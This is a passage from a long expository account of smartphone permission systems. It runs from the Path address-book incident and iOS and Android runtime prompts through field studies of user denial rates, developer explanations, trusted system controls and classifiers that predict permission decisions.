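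Path's chief executive, Dave Morin, replied that the company used the contacts only to help people find friends on the service. According to the digital rights group EFF, he also called the technique an industry standard, and within a day researchers found evidence of similar behavior in other apps. Path apologized, deleted the data and released a version that asked permission first.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later charged Path with deceiving its users. The app had offered three ways to find friends, including searching the phone's contacts, but it collected the address book even from people who had not chosen that option. It did this when they first opened the new version and each time they signed back in. Path settled and agreed to independent privacy assessments every other year for 20 years. It also paid $800,000, but that was for collecting personal information from about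 3,000 children without their parents' consent.

Apple's guidelines already prohibited apps from collecting contacts without permission, as an Apple spokesman said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Apps collecting address book data are 'in violation,' says Apple*. But nothing in iOS enforced the rule, and Path had passed Apple's review. After members of Congress wrote to Apple about the matter, the company promised that a future release would require explicit user approval.

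### The new prompts in iOS 6

iOS 6, released in September 2012, added prompts for contacts, calendars, reminders and photos. According to Apple's *iOS SDK Release Notes for iOS 6*, the contacts and calendar prompts followed ask on first use, and users could change their answers in Settings. Developers could add a sentence to the prompt explaining why the app wanted the data, and Apple later made this compulsory.

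The change affected every app at once. *Privacy Support in iOS and OS X*, a talk at Apple's developer conference that June (Neuenschwander, 2012), explained how the prompts worked with existing apps. iOS kept the protected data outside the app's sandbox until the user approved. The app called the same function as before, and the call triggered the prompt, so developers did not have to recompile or resubmit their apps. An app that requested contacts immediately received an empty address book, which let it keep running while the user decided. If the user agreed, iOS notified the app that the contacts had changed, and the app loaded them. If the user later changed the setting, iOS closed the app so that it would restart with the correct access.

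Some existing apps had probably never had to handle an empty address book. MacRumors' *Apple Requires User Permission Before Apps Can Access Personal Data in iOS* (2012) quoted Apple's instruction that apps must be prepared for a refusal and adjust their behavior.

Even with the prompt, someone who allowed Path to look for friends still had to trust the company with the whole address book.

### Android's hidden switches

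Google had argued against permission prompts during use, saying that their inconvenience works "to the detriment of security" (quoted in Hornyack, Han and colleagues, *These Aren't the Droids You're Looking For*, 2011). But in July 2013, Android 4.3 included App Ops, a settings screen that let users switch off an app's individual permissions after installing it. Google had left the screen out of the settings menu, but people soon found it and published small apps that opened it.

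Google removed access to App Ops in Android 4.4.2 that December, saying it had released the screen by accident and that switching permissions off could break apps. The same update fixed security flaws, so people who wanted to keep App Ops had to go without the fixes.

### What broke when apps lost their data

Hornyack and colleagues had already measured how often apps break. They built AppFence, a modified version of Android that could protect data in two ways. It could give an app false or empty data, such as a fixed location in California or an empty address book, or it could let the app read the real data, track that data through the app and block any message that contained it.

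The researchers tested 50 popular apps, chosen partly because they requested many permissions. For each app, they wrote a script that carried out its main tasks. The scripts averaged 24 commands, with a screenshot taken after each one. The researchers ran the scripts with and without AppFence and compared the screenshots. When it was unclear how serious a problem was, they chose the more severe category. The table shows how many apps fell into each category when AppFence protected all 12 kinds of sensitive data at once.

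| Effect on the app | False or empty data | Blocked messages to any server | Blocked messages to known advertising and analytics servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 16 | 45 |
| Only the advertisements disappeared | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| A secondary function failed | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| The main function failed or the app crashed | 8 | 13 | 1 |

Blocking only the advertising and analytics servers did little harm, but an app could get around it by sending the data through its own server first. The harm from supplying false data, or from blocking any message that contained the real data, depended on the type of data. A false device ID affected six of the 43 apps that could read it. All six were games that lost a high-score profile shared with other games. Blocking messages that contained the ID affected 15 or 16 apps, because many sent it when they started or when the user logged in. For contacts,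 an empty address book affected four of 14 apps, including some in which users could no longer choose whom to call or message, while blocking affected only two.

With the better method for each app, 33 of the 50 (66%) worked without side effects. That figure assumes someone already knows which method suits each app. The other 17 had features that needed to send the data off the phone, such as a search for nearby coffee shops that sent the user's location to a server. No setting could keep the location on the phone without breaking that feature.

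Google was therefore right that cutting access would break some apps, although most of the apps tested could lose access to a lot of data without harm. The sample probably overstates the damage to ordinary apps, which request fewer permissions. But the scripts covered only the main tasks, so they may have missed failures elsewhere. AppFence also hid the loss of access from apps, and an outright refusal could be more disruptive because it can crash an app.

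### How often apps used permissions out of sight

Neither installation lists nor runtime prompts show what an app does after it has permission. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded what apps did with their permissions during a week of ordinary phone use. In October 2014 they advertised on Craigslist for a study of how people use smartphones, without mentioning privacy. Participants put their own SIM cards into phones running a modified version of Android 4.1.1 and used those phones in place of their own. The researchers collected usable data from 36 people.

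The phones recorded every permission check and whether the user could see that the app was running. They also took occasional screenshots when an app used any of the 12 permissions for which Felt and colleagues had recommended runtime prompts in 2012. In one week the phones logged 27 million requests, more than 100,000 per person per day.

| What the user could see | Share of requests |
|---|---|
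| The app was open on the screen | 12.0% |
| The app ran in the background but gave a sign, such as music or a notification | 12.9% |
| The user had switched to another app | 0.7% |
| A background service ran without any sign | 14.4% |
| The screen was off | 60.0% |

Apps that were out of sight made 75.1% of the 27 million requests. Most requests were harmless, however. Apps out of sight checked whether the phone was online about 31,000 times per person per day, and Facebook, at its fastest, did so almost five times a second.

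Apps obtained sensitive data (locations, text messages or browsing history) about 5,100 times per person per day, and more than three-quarters of the time the app was out of sight. Nearly all of that hidden access was to location, while apps that read text messages were usually visible. Android displayed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps mostly got locations from cell towers, Wi-Fi networks or earlier readings, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

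At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots, learned what each app had accessed and said whether they would have prevented it. They would have blocked 35% of 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. The most common reason, given for 53% of the requests they would have blocked, was that the app did not need the data for what it was doing. One participant said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." Participants objected to 29% of requests from visible apps and 43% of requests from apps in the background.

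These answers had no consequences for the participants, since no app stopped working when they said they would have refused. Some participants may also have misjudged what an app needed. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), people accepted 84% of real runtime prompts.

Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that Android should use prompts for some requests, because people could judge a request better if they saw it while using the app. But apps obtained sensitive data about every 17 seconds, so asking each time was impractical. They also rejected Apple's approach of asking only the first time, because someone might reasonably let an app use their location while looking at a map, and the app could then keep reading it with the screen off. They wanted phones to learn which requests would surprise a particular user and ask only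 about those.

### How Android 6.0 asked

Google adopted ask-on-first-use in Android 6.0, released in October 2015. People could now install an app without approving any dangerous permissions. The study by Wijesekera and colleagues came out the same year, so it is better evidence about the merits of the change than about Google's reasons for it.

Android 6.0 sorted the dangerous permissions into nine groups: calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone, phone, body sensors, text messages and storage. The permission dialog described the whole group rather than the particular permission an app wanted. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, give the example of a dialog asking whether Snapchat may "make and manage phone calls". The same words appear if the app wants only the phone's unique ID, which the dialog doesn't mention.

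In a survey by Shen and colleagues, only 6.1% of respondents could accurately identify everything the permission groups allowed after reading the system's descriptions. This standard is strict, much like the one behind the 3% figure for Android's installation warnings, so the other 94% may have understood some of what the groups allowed.

An approval lasted until the user withdrew it. It also applied when the app was in the background, the weakness Wijesekera and colleagues had identified in asking only once. An app could ask again after a refusal, but from the second request onwards the dialog included a box the user could tick to stop further requests. iOS did not let an app repeat its prompt, so users who changed their minds had to go to Settings.

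Google moved internet access from Android's "dangerous" permissions to its "normal" ones, so users could not refuse it or switch it off in the standard settings. This spared them a permission request from almost every app.

Users could now switch any permission group on or off for each app in Settings, as App Ops had briefly allowed. This worked even for apps written before Android 6.0. If a user switched off contacts for an older app, Android warned that the app might stop working properly, then gave the app empty data using the App Ops code still in the system. Newer apps received an explicit refusal, so AppFence's results are most relevant to the older ones.

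### Developers who kept the installation list

Every Android app declares a target version, the version of Android its developer prepared it for. Apple had applied its new prompts to existing apps immediately, but Google applied runtime prompts only to apps that targeted Android 6.0 or later. An app with an older target still received all its permissions at installation, even on a new phone. Its developer could keep publishing updates without changing the target.

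Mayya and Viswanathan (2019), in *Delaying Informed Consent*, studied who took advantage of this. They installed 13,599 popular apps on simulated phones and updated them every month from April 2016 to March 2018, recording each app's target version and permissions. They grouped similar apps and counted a permission as essential if more than 75% of the group requested it. Location would be essential for a navigation app, for example, but access to the call log would not.

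Apps that requested more non-essential permissions, relative to their harmless ones, switched to runtime prompts later, while essential permissions did not affect the timing. The apps that delayed had not been slow to adopt Android 5, which still listed permissions at installation. Viswanathan told Maryland Today, his university's news site, that the researchers had expected operational reasons for the delay, not strategic ones.

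The delay could also have an innocent cause, since apps with many dangerous permissions needed more new code to handle prompts and refusals, and adopting Android 5 involved no such work. This explanation is less likely because essential permissions also needed that code but did not predict a delay. The 75% rule is a bigger weakness because it classes a permission as non-essential when an app needs it for an unusual feature that its competitors lack.

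The researchers also compared 2,628 apps that switched with 2,628 similar apps that had not. After switching, apps cut their non-essential permissions by about 6% and kept their essential ones. The prospect of users seeing a prompt seems to have discouraged some unnecessary requests, although the reduction was small. Apps that switched late made larger cuts than those that switched early.

In the 2025 version of their study, Mayya and Viswanathan found that apps that delayed switching lost downloads and user ratings, and that frequent updates only partly made up for the losses. Apps that displayed advertising and requested excessive permissions were more likely to wait, which suggests that their developers accepted the losses to keep collecting data. The effect on ratings may have been slight, since the 2019 paper estimated the gain from switching at about 0.1%, or 0.004 stars for an average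 app.

Google Play closed the gap by requiring new apps to target Android 8.0 or later from August 2018, and updates to existing apps to do the same from November. Developers who wanted to keep publishing had to accept runtime prompts. The rule did not affect apps that were no longer updated.

Many people still had such apps when the rule took effect. Between June and September 2018, Shen and colleagues collected the settings of 4,636 people whose phones supported runtime prompts, and 61.8% had at least one app that could bypass the prompts. These people had installed a tool for checking permissions, so they were probably more careful than most. In a separate survey of 180 Android users, 38.3% wrongly expected an older app to ask for permissions during use.

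Google dealt with the remaining apps through Android itself. Android 10, released in 2019, showed users an older app's permissions when they first opened it and let them switch some off. Since 2023, Android 14 has blocked new installations of apps that target versions before 6.0, because some malware targeted older versions to avoid the prompts.

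## 2015–2026: what people answer when an app asks during use

Google had long worried that people who saw too many prompts would approve them all. Android 6.0 let researchers test this, because users now answered separately for each app and permission group. If people granted whatever an app requested, refusals would be rare and would not depend on which permission it requested.

### About one request in six refused

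*Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, by Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, followed 157 Android users in the United States for six weeks. Participants used their own phones and chose their own apps. A survey app detected their permission decisions and asked for their reasons immediately afterwards, at most three times a day. The researchers advertised the study as being about how people interact with apps and did not mention privacy until the final questionnaire.

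Participants refused 437 of 2,676 requests, a denial rate of 16%. Nearly half (49%) refused at least once. They could give several reasons for each decision. For 68% of approvals, they said they wanted to use a feature that needed the permission, and for 32% they said they trusted the developer. They gave three main reasons for refusing, each for about 40% of refusals: they thought the app should not need the permission, they expected it to work anyway, or they knew they could grant the permission later. They cited wanting the prompt to go away for only 10% of approvals and 13% of refusals, although someone who taps without thinking may not report it accurately.

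*A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) used a similar design on a much larger scale. The researchers recruited 1,719 people in ten countries and regions through online advertisements and recorded 36,152 decisions, with each person taking part for 30 days. Participants denied 16.7% of requests, almost the same rate as in the earlier study. Denial rates ranged from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone.

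Participants refused 12% of requests in the United States, 13% in India, 14% in South Africa, 24% in Spain and 25% in Argentina. Hong Kong had the highest rate, 33%, but only 73 participants. The participants were people who click on advertisements and will let an app monitor their phone for $10, a sum worth more in some countries than in others. Cao and colleagues therefore did not attribute the differences to national culture.

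A difference between groups can also turn out smaller in a larger sample. Bonné and colleagues found that women refused requests more often than men, at 20% against 11%. In the ten-country study the rates were 18% and 16%, though the difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors.

### People refuse what they did not expect

After some of the decisions, Cao and colleagues asked participants whether they had expected the request. Participants had expected 72% of the requests. They refused 12.2% of those and 26.9% of the ones they had not expected. The difference held for every type of permission the researchers compared, and it remained when they controlled for country, age, attitudes to privacy and other factors. Because participants answered the question after deciding, some may have called a request unexpected to justify refusing it.

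The researchers had also asked participants at installation which permissions they thought an app would need. For each of the six most requested permissions, apps never made most of the requests that participants predicted. The predictions were also only weakly related to later decisions. Participants denied 14.2% of the requests they had not predicted and 10.2% of those they had. This supports the case for asking during use, when people know more about what the app does.

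Participants still approved 73% of the requests they did not expect. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since an app can have a good reason for a request that its user did not foresee. Users usually learn that reason from the developer.

### Explanations raise approval

The purpose texts that Apple introduced in iOS 6 were optional at first. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) examined about 4,000 iOS apps and found such text in only 19% of permission requests, according to a summary by Cao and colleagues. In an online survey, Tan's team also found that people were significantly more likely to approve a request that came with an explanation.

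On Android, where explanations are still optional, Cao and colleagues found them in 15% of apps. The denial rate was 7.1% for requests with an explanation and 15.4% for requests without one. The researchers point out that the count may leave out some refusals of explained requests. An Android app usually shows its explanation in its own dialog, with buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now". If the user taps "Not now", the app may never trigger the system's prompt, in which case the study did not count a refusal.

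Cao and colleagues found 540 of these hidden refusals in English-language messages alone. They had collected about 1,800 explanations that came before a recorded answer, and a 7.1% denial rate gives roughly 130 counted refusals. Adding the 540 would raise the rate to about 28%, well above the rate for unexplained requests. This calculation is rough because the two counts come from different procedures and some people may have dismissed the same message repeatedly. But it means the field data alone cannot show that explanations make people more willing to approve.

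*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment, which gives better evidence. It used interactive mock-ups of 30 Android apps, each in four versions. The app asked for a permission either as soon as it opened or when the user reached the feature that needed it, with or without an explanation. Each of 473 online participants tried all four versions, each with a different app, and said whether they would approve the request.

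Participants approved 74% of requests made at launch without an explanation, and 92% of those made in context with one. The researchers estimated that an explanation multiplied the odds of approval (approvals divided by refusals) by 2.73, and that asking in context multiplied them by 1.48. Together, these effects raise the odds from about 2.8 to about 11.5, which corresponds to the rise from 74% to 92%. By the same arithmetic, an explanation alone would bring approval to about 89%, and asking in context alone to about 81%.

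Explanations also made participants feel better informed, especially when the app asked for permission at launch. Elbitar and colleagues recommended that developers always explain their requests. However, their participants knew the study was about permissions, and no real data was at stake.

### Approval does not depend on a good explanation

The explanations in the experiment were better than many in real apps because they named a specific purpose, such as finding nearby bus stops. Elbitar and colleagues analyzed 2,569 requests in real apps and found explanations for 16%. Only about half of those explanations gave the user new information. The others contained little beyond the claim that the app needed the permission to "work perfectly" or "run normally".

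Some explanations are also wrong. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant proportion of explanations misstated the permission's purpose. Shen and colleagues report that in some cases the text mentioned only a basic permission when the app was requesting more.

People seem more likely to approve a request that comes with an explanation, even when they take in little of it. Participants in the experiment correctly recalled all or part of only 49% of the explanations they had just seen, and most of their other answers had nothing to do with the text. Cao and colleagues recorded a lower denial rate for explained requests, but that rate covers explanations of every quality because the researchers could not judge quality from the text alone. Neither team deliberately showed people an empty or false explanation, so there is only indirect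 evidence that one would work as well as a true one. Still, a developer who wants approval has little incentive to write a careful explanation.

Many users also think the developer's explanation comes from a more neutral source. In the experiment, 37% of participants believed it came from the operating system. Shen and colleagues showed iPhone users a real prompt and found that 54.7% either attributed its explanation to the system or did not know who had written it. Some interviewees reasoned that Apple must have written the explanations because they looked the same in every app. Apple shows the developer's text inside its own dialog without saying who wrote it.

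### What people believed they had approved

The 6.1% of people who correctly identified everything the permission groups allowed had to answer four questions without a mistake. The individual answers that Shen and colleagues collected show which permissions people misunderstood. About 37% wrongly thought that the camera permission let an app read existing photos. On Android, 76.5% did not know that the phone permission exposed the device's unique ID. Only 24% of Android users asked about the contacts permission knew that it also revealed their Google account's email address. People did much better on location, where 80.5% of Android answers were entirely correct.

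Wording can correct some of these mistakes. Apple added to its location prompt a button that limited access to when the app was in use. With that button present, 83% of iPhone users understood that "Always allow" let the app read their location in the background. Shen and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 study, from before the button existed, in which only 17% knew that background apps could have the same access as apps on the screen.

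People who understand a permission are sometimes less likely to approve it. In a second survey, Shen and colleagues showed 1,200 people requests from three invented apps and then tested what they knew about the permissions. Among iPhone users, 56% of those who understood the calendar permission approved a ride-sharing app's request for it, compared with 66% of those who did not. Among Android users, the figures for an energy company's request for location were 74% and 83%. Approval of a restaurant app's request for contacts did not differ significantly between people who understood the permission and those who did not. People who understand permissions may also differ in other ways, so the survey does not prove that teaching people about a permission would lower approval.

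People may also regret an approval once they are told exactly what it covers. When asked right after approving a permission, participants in the six-week study by Bonné and colleagues said they minded giving access 10% of the time. At the end of the study, they were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of the permissions the researchers asked about. In this final questionnaire, the researchers asked about specific data, such as photos, whereas earlier they had named only the permission, such as storage. They also included approvals from before the study began. The rise from 10% to 29% therefore reflects these differences as well as any change of mind.

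Many people do not know which permissions they have granted. For two weeks in 2022, Prange, Knierim and colleagues monitored the phones of 132 Android users, mostly young Europeans, and asked them every day whether particular apps currently had particular permissions (*I do (not) need that Feature!*, 2024).

| Actual state of the permission | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
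| Granted | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Denied | 34% | 31% | 36% |

The 21% in the first row matters most for privacy, because in those cases people believed they had blocked access that an app still had. Forgetting is easy to understand, since the average participant had 99 apps, which together held about 280 permissions. Although 125 of the 132 participants knew they could withdraw a permission later, people who wrongly believe that a permission is already off have no reason to do so.

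### Decisions that begin before the prompt

Some people have largely made up their minds by the time a prompt appears. Riyadh, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *From Discovery to Decisions*, interviewed 19 Android users in the United States about how they find, choose and install apps. About half said they relied on apps they had used before, and about half said they trusted recommendations from friends, family or colleagues. One participant checked an app less thoroughly if her husband or a friend already used it, because she assumed they had checked it.

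People had little choice about using other apps. Banks, employers and schools required some of them, and one parent had to install an app to receive news about youth sports. Someone in that position can refuse a permission only if the app works without it. The interviews show how such pressures affect people's answers to permission prompts, but they rely on 19 people's memories of their habits, so they cannot show how common each pressure is.

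In a field study by Bonné and colleagues, participants named permissions as a factor in only 5% of installations. They gave trust in the developer as a reason for almost a third of approvals, and the belief that the app would not work without the permission for almost a quarter. Even so, most of the 309 app users surveyed for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) considered granting a permission their own choice and responsibility.

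### One stored answer for many situations

All these denial rates come from phones that ask on first use, so they leave out the later occasions when Android reuses the answer. For *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy* (2022), Mendes, Brandão and colleagues replaced Android's permission system with their own to find out what people would have answered on those occasions. They lent modified phones to 93 people in Portugal, mostly students, for at least a week and installed each person's usual apps.

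Whenever an app checked whether it had a permission, the phone prompted the user to allow or deny access and to say whether they had expected the request, given what they were doing with the phone. These prompts appeared even when the app was in the background or the user had already approved the permission. To keep the interruptions bearable, the phone reused each answer for 30 minutes.

Apps still made about 837 requests per person per day. Participants answered about 25 of these, and the phone handled most of the rest by reusing a recent answer or letting the prompt expire. Over the whole study they answered 65,261 requests and refused 34%, twice the rate in the earlier studies. They had not expected 46% of the requests, and they allowed 38% of these, compared with 92% of the requests they had expected.

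Mendes and colleagues then counted how often a participant refused an app a permission after allowing it the same permission earlier. This happened 9,950 times, accounting for 15% of all answered requests and 45% of all refusals. The phones ran Android 9, which would have granted all of these requests without asking. The 15% may include some refusals that came from a lasting change of mind or irritation at repeated prompts, rather than from a new situation.

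The difference between asking once and asking repeatedly was much larger for some permissions than for others. The table compares denial rates in the two studies.

| Permission | Cao and colleagues, mostly first requests | Mendes and colleagues, repeated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 30% | 31% |
| Calendar | 25% | 19% |
| Contacts | 19% | 38% |
| Location | 15% | 38% |
| Storage | 12% | 17% |

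The two groups of participants were very different, so small differences between their results mean little. Denial rates for contacts and location at least doubled. Part of the reason is that each request is counted separately, so a few apps that request contacts all day can dominate the denial rate for that permission.

Wijesekera and colleagues argued in 2015 that people object more when an app is out of sight. Mendes and colleagues later found that visibility had only a small effect on decisions. Participants allowed 68% of requests from visible apps and 62% of those from apps in the background. Visibility affected expectations more, as participants expected about 60% of requests from visible apps and 34% of those from the background. Some participants refused or approved nearly everything, but most followed their expectations.

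Users want narrower options than a permanent yes. Participants in Cao and colleagues' study said they would rather have granted the permission temporarily for 24% of the approvals they were surveyed about. Android 10 let people allow location only while they were using the app, and participants with that version chose this option for two-thirds of their location approvals. Android 11 added an option to allow location, the microphone or the camera just once. These options help when a person can foresee the situations that matter. Asking again in every new situation is impractical at 837 requests a day, so researchers have tried to predict people's answers instead.

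### What an approval rate measures

Suppose someone lets a map app use their location while driving, but would refuse the nine later checks the app makes with the screen off. This person's approval rate depends on how often the phone asks, even though their wishes stay the same. The rate is 100% if the phone asks only on first use (one approval for one request) and 10% if it asks every time (one approval for ten requests).

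That difference helps explain why the figures vary so much. In 2015, participants looking back over a week told Wijesekera and colleagues that they would have blocked 35% of requests. Bonné and colleagues, whose figure was 16%, suggested that people might be growing more comfortable granting permissions through runtime prompts, but also noted that the earlier study had asked about repeated use and theirs only about first use. The later result from Portugal makes repeated use the more convincing explanation, because people making real decisions about repeated requests refused 34%.

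People may also approve most requests because they chose their apps carefully. Of the 1,027 participants for whom Cao and colleagues had enough data, 296 expressed strong concern about privacy yet refused fewer requests than average. Participants with strong privacy concerns had expected 75% of the requests they received, compared with 69% for the others, so some of them may have picked apps whose requests they understood. The 296 may also just not have acted on their stated concerns. Developers affect the approval rate too, by deciding what to ask for and when. They can also show their own dialog before the system's, which can keep refusals out of the count.

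The approval rate also counts automatic approvals as consent, just as it does considered ones. When Prange and colleagues asked people why they had granted a permission, the most common reason was "I wanted to enable a feature of the app", given for 227 of 440 approvals. But participants also chose "The app asked for it" 117 times and "I didn't think about it" 106 times.

People do not simply grant whatever an app asks for. They refuse some permissions more often than others, and unexpected requests more often than expected ones. These differences are better evidence of people's judgment than the overall approval rate is, and the same is true for AI agents' tool calls. But none of these field studies included requests that the researchers knew to be harmful, so neither the differences nor the 84% approval rate shows how many harmful requests people would have caught.

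## 2012–2026: ways to ask less often

The field studies support asking during use, but apps read data far too often for a phone to ask every time. In 2012, Felt and colleagues addressed this conflict by treating people's attention as a limited resource that each prompt depletes. They argued that a platform should choose how to ask for each permission instead of using one method for all of them, as most platforms did at the time.

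### Five questions for each permission

Under their procedure, a platform's designer asks five questions about a permission, in order, and stops at the first one that settles the method.

1. Can the user easily undo the action? If so, the system grants the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be only an annoyance? If so, the system also grants it automatically.
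3. Did the user start the action? If so, the system supplies a trusted control, which is a button or selection screen that appears inside the app but belongs to the system.
4. Can the user alter the action, for example by choosing some photos instead of all of them? If so, a trusted control is again the answer.
5. Must the action work when the user cannot approve it at that moment? If so, the user approves it at installation. If not, the system shows a runtime prompt.

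Suppose someone writes a text message in an app they have downloaded. A sent message can't be taken back and may cost money, so the first two questions don't settle the case. But the user wrote the message and is about to send it, so the third question leads to a trusted control, a Send button supplied by the system. Pressing it permits that one message. An app that texts a rent reminder every month, whether or not anyone is using the phone, would reach the fifth question and need approval at installation.

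Felt and colleagues surveyed 3,115 smartphone users to find out which permissions people considered minor, then applied the procedure to 83 permissions from several platforms. The system could grant 55% automatically and use trusted controls for 23%. Another 16% needed runtime prompts, and 6% needed approval at installation. In the 20 most popular free iPhone apps, this would have meant an average of one runtime prompt for every four apps. The researchers worked this out by examining the apps, and no users tried the design.

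When a permission is granted automatically, users lose the chance to stop an abuse before it happens. Felt and colleagues wanted the system to show, for instance, which app had last changed the wallpaper, so that people could reverse the change and remove the app, an approach that works only while few apps misbehave.

Trusted controls are hard to fit to every app. In a cycling app that takes a photo at regular distances, the user doesn't press a button for each photo, so the researchers suggested that the app use the video button, with a recording notice flashing throughout the ride. They also warned platforms against offering two ways to get the same permission. Android had a trusted way to send text messages, but developers often requested the broader permission anyway, perhaps because they preferred to design their own screens.

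### Pressing the button grants the access

The same year, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues worked out in *User-Driven Access Control* how a trusted control could grant access safely. A photo app reserves a space on its screen, and the operating system draws a camera button there. The app cannot alter or cover the button. The button becomes active only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which prevents an app from moving it under a finger about to tap something else. When the user presses it, a system program takes the picture and passes it to the app. The app receives one photo and never controls the camera, so it cannot save the access for later.

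To find out how many apps could work this way, the researchers went through the menus of 100 popular Android apps in November 2011. They found 143 uses of protected resources, 62% of which directly followed something the user did. Only five apps would have needed permanent access if the system also offered controls for scheduled tasks and displayed some content, such as the calendar, on the app's behalf.

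Wijesekera and colleagues later objected that a button can't govern every access, because apps use protected data too often, and too often without the user's involvement. The two findings are compatible because an app that checks the location all day counts once in the survey by Roesner and colleagues but makes hundreds of requests on a real phone.

Developers give up some control over how their apps look. Roesner and colleagues judged that a button with a few adjustable features, such as color and size, could replace 73% of the interface elements they examined. But a fixed design doesn't prevent every trick. The researchers point out that a dishonest tic-tac-toe game could use location buttons as its circles.

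### Pickers and buttons in current products

System pickers, which are selection screens run by the operating system, are the most familiar way to ask for permission less often. A photo picker on iOS or Android shows users their whole library but gives the app only the pictures they choose.

Android took longer to narrow access to contacts. According to Android Authority, the older contact picker handled one contact at a time and did not let people limit which details they shared. Many developers requested READ_CONTACTS instead, which is consistent with the warning about offering two methods. Android 17's new picker gives an app temporary access to only the details the user selects, such as a phone number, according to Android's documentation. Malwarebytes reports in *Android 17 ends all-or-nothing access to your contacts* that Google also plans to reserve READ_CONTACTS for apps that cannot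 work without it.

Apple has offered a location button since iOS 15. According to Apple's *LocationButton*, the user must confirm the first press, and each later press lets the app look up the location, without a dialog, until the app is no longer in use. *Redefining Location Privacy* (Clifford and Rulhania, 2026) describes a similar button for Android 17, which Google made available for testing in March 2026. Developers can change the button's colors and shape but not its location icon. On Android 16 and earlier, pressing the button opens the ordinary prompt.

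Websites can embed such buttons too. Chrome's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes a location button available from version 144. Google's *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) announces one for the camera and microphone, available from version 151. Chrome checks that the buttons are opaque, legible and within certain sizes, much as Roesner and colleagues proposed. A click still opens a permission prompt unless the user has already allowed access, but the buttons ensure that the user starts the request and let people reverse an earlier refusal without searching through the browser's settings.

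The measured effects of Chrome's button come from companies that tried an earlier version. Cisco found that about 10% of people who had refused access later granted it through the old prompts, compared with more than 65% through the button. At Zoom, failures to turn on the camera or microphone fell by 46.9%, according to Chrome's *Rethink web permissions* (2025). Zoom compared results before and after the change, and its count included devices blocked by the computer's own settings. ZapImóveis, a Brazilian property site, gave the button to only some of its users. Of those who had previously refused to share their location, 54.4% granted it when they later tried a feature that needed it, but Chrome's team gives no matching figure for users without the button.

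All of these companies wanted access and measured how often they got it. Someone who has accidentally blocked their microphone before a meeting clearly benefits, but none of the companies tested whether people understood what they were allowing, or whether a site with no good reason to ask would have gained just as much.

### When a click counts as permission

Most apps already have their own buttons for these actions. Micinski, Votipka and colleagues studied whether people take an ordinary click as permission in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*. They first tracked what 150 popular apps did and when. The apps used the microphone, camera, storage and calendar almost entirely in connection with something the user had pressed or was looking at. They used contacts and location in the background as well.

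The researchers then showed 961 people slides of an invented coffee-shop finder or fitness tracker and asked what data the app had just accessed. When the app accessed data after a click on a clearly labelled button, 90% expected it. That fell to 72% when the app only displayed a notification, and to 25% when nothing on the screen indicated the access.

Each participant also saw a second scene. Those who had watched an app use data after a click were no more likely to expect it to use the same data later in the background. This is a problem for ask-on-first-use, which also applies the answer a user gives during a click to background access. A request shown at launch did make people more likely to expect later access, perhaps because it suggested that the app could use the data at any time.

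Micinski and colleagues concluded that a related click could replace a permission prompt, but that background access should need its own approval, possibly at launch. Elbitar and colleagues found that people approve fewer requests made at launch, so developers have little reason to follow the second recommendation. The survey by Micinski and colleagues also measured what people expected rather than what they would accept.

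### Predicting the answer

Buttons don't help when an app reads data with the screen off. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tried to predict how users would have answered in such cases. In early 2016 they installed modified software on the phones of 131 people from a research panel at the University at Buffalo. About once a day, participants saw a description of a request an app had just made and said whether they would have allowed it. Their answers had no effect on the app. Participants wanted to refuse 60% of the 4,224 requests. More than half of the requests were for the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location.

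The researchers used these answers to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It sorted requests into "allow" and "deny" using several features:

- the type of permission, the time of day and whether the requesting app was visible;
- how often the user had refused this permission to this app in the past, when the app was similarly visible or hidden;
- how often the user had refused this permission while the same app was open on the screen, whichever app was asking.

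The researchers had expected people's habits, such as how they locked their phones, to be useful too, but the most accurate version left them out.

The classifier also gave a probability for each prediction, and the researchers set the threshold for acting on it at 0.6. The phone would refuse a request without asking the user if the predicted probability of a refusal was 0.9, but would show a prompt if it was 0.55.

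The table compares the classifier with ask-on-first-use, each after about 12 prompts. The figures are median accuracies, except the last, which is calculated from the 43% drop in errors that Wijesekera and colleagues report.

| Participants | Ask on first use | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 84.6% | 96.8% |
| The 53% who allowed or refused nearly everything | 93.3% | Close to 100% |
| The 47% whose answers varied | 64.5% | About 80% |

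The classifier's 96.8% accuracy is high mainly because more than half of the participants were easy to predict. For participants who decided case by case, it got about one answer in five wrong.

Prompting users when the classifier was unsure did not solve this problem. After 12 prompts, for ten of the participants, the classifier was unsure about at least one request. Its median accuracy for those ten was only 60%, and it was unsure about 18% of their requests on average. At one sensitive request every 15 seconds, they would see a prompt about every minute and a half. The researchers suggested limiting the prompts for such people and accepting more mistakes.

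In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (2018), Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues then tested a classifier that ran on the phone and actually refused requests. Thirty-seven people used the phones for a week. When the classifier refused a request, the phone usually gave the app harmless false data, such as whale song instead of microphone audio. Among the 31 people whose classifier worked properly, its median accuracy was 90%, compared with 80% for ask on first use. The paper's introduction gives 95%, but that figure comes from a later analysis not run on the phones. The classifier needed 12 prompts for most people, while ask on first use would have needed a median of 15.

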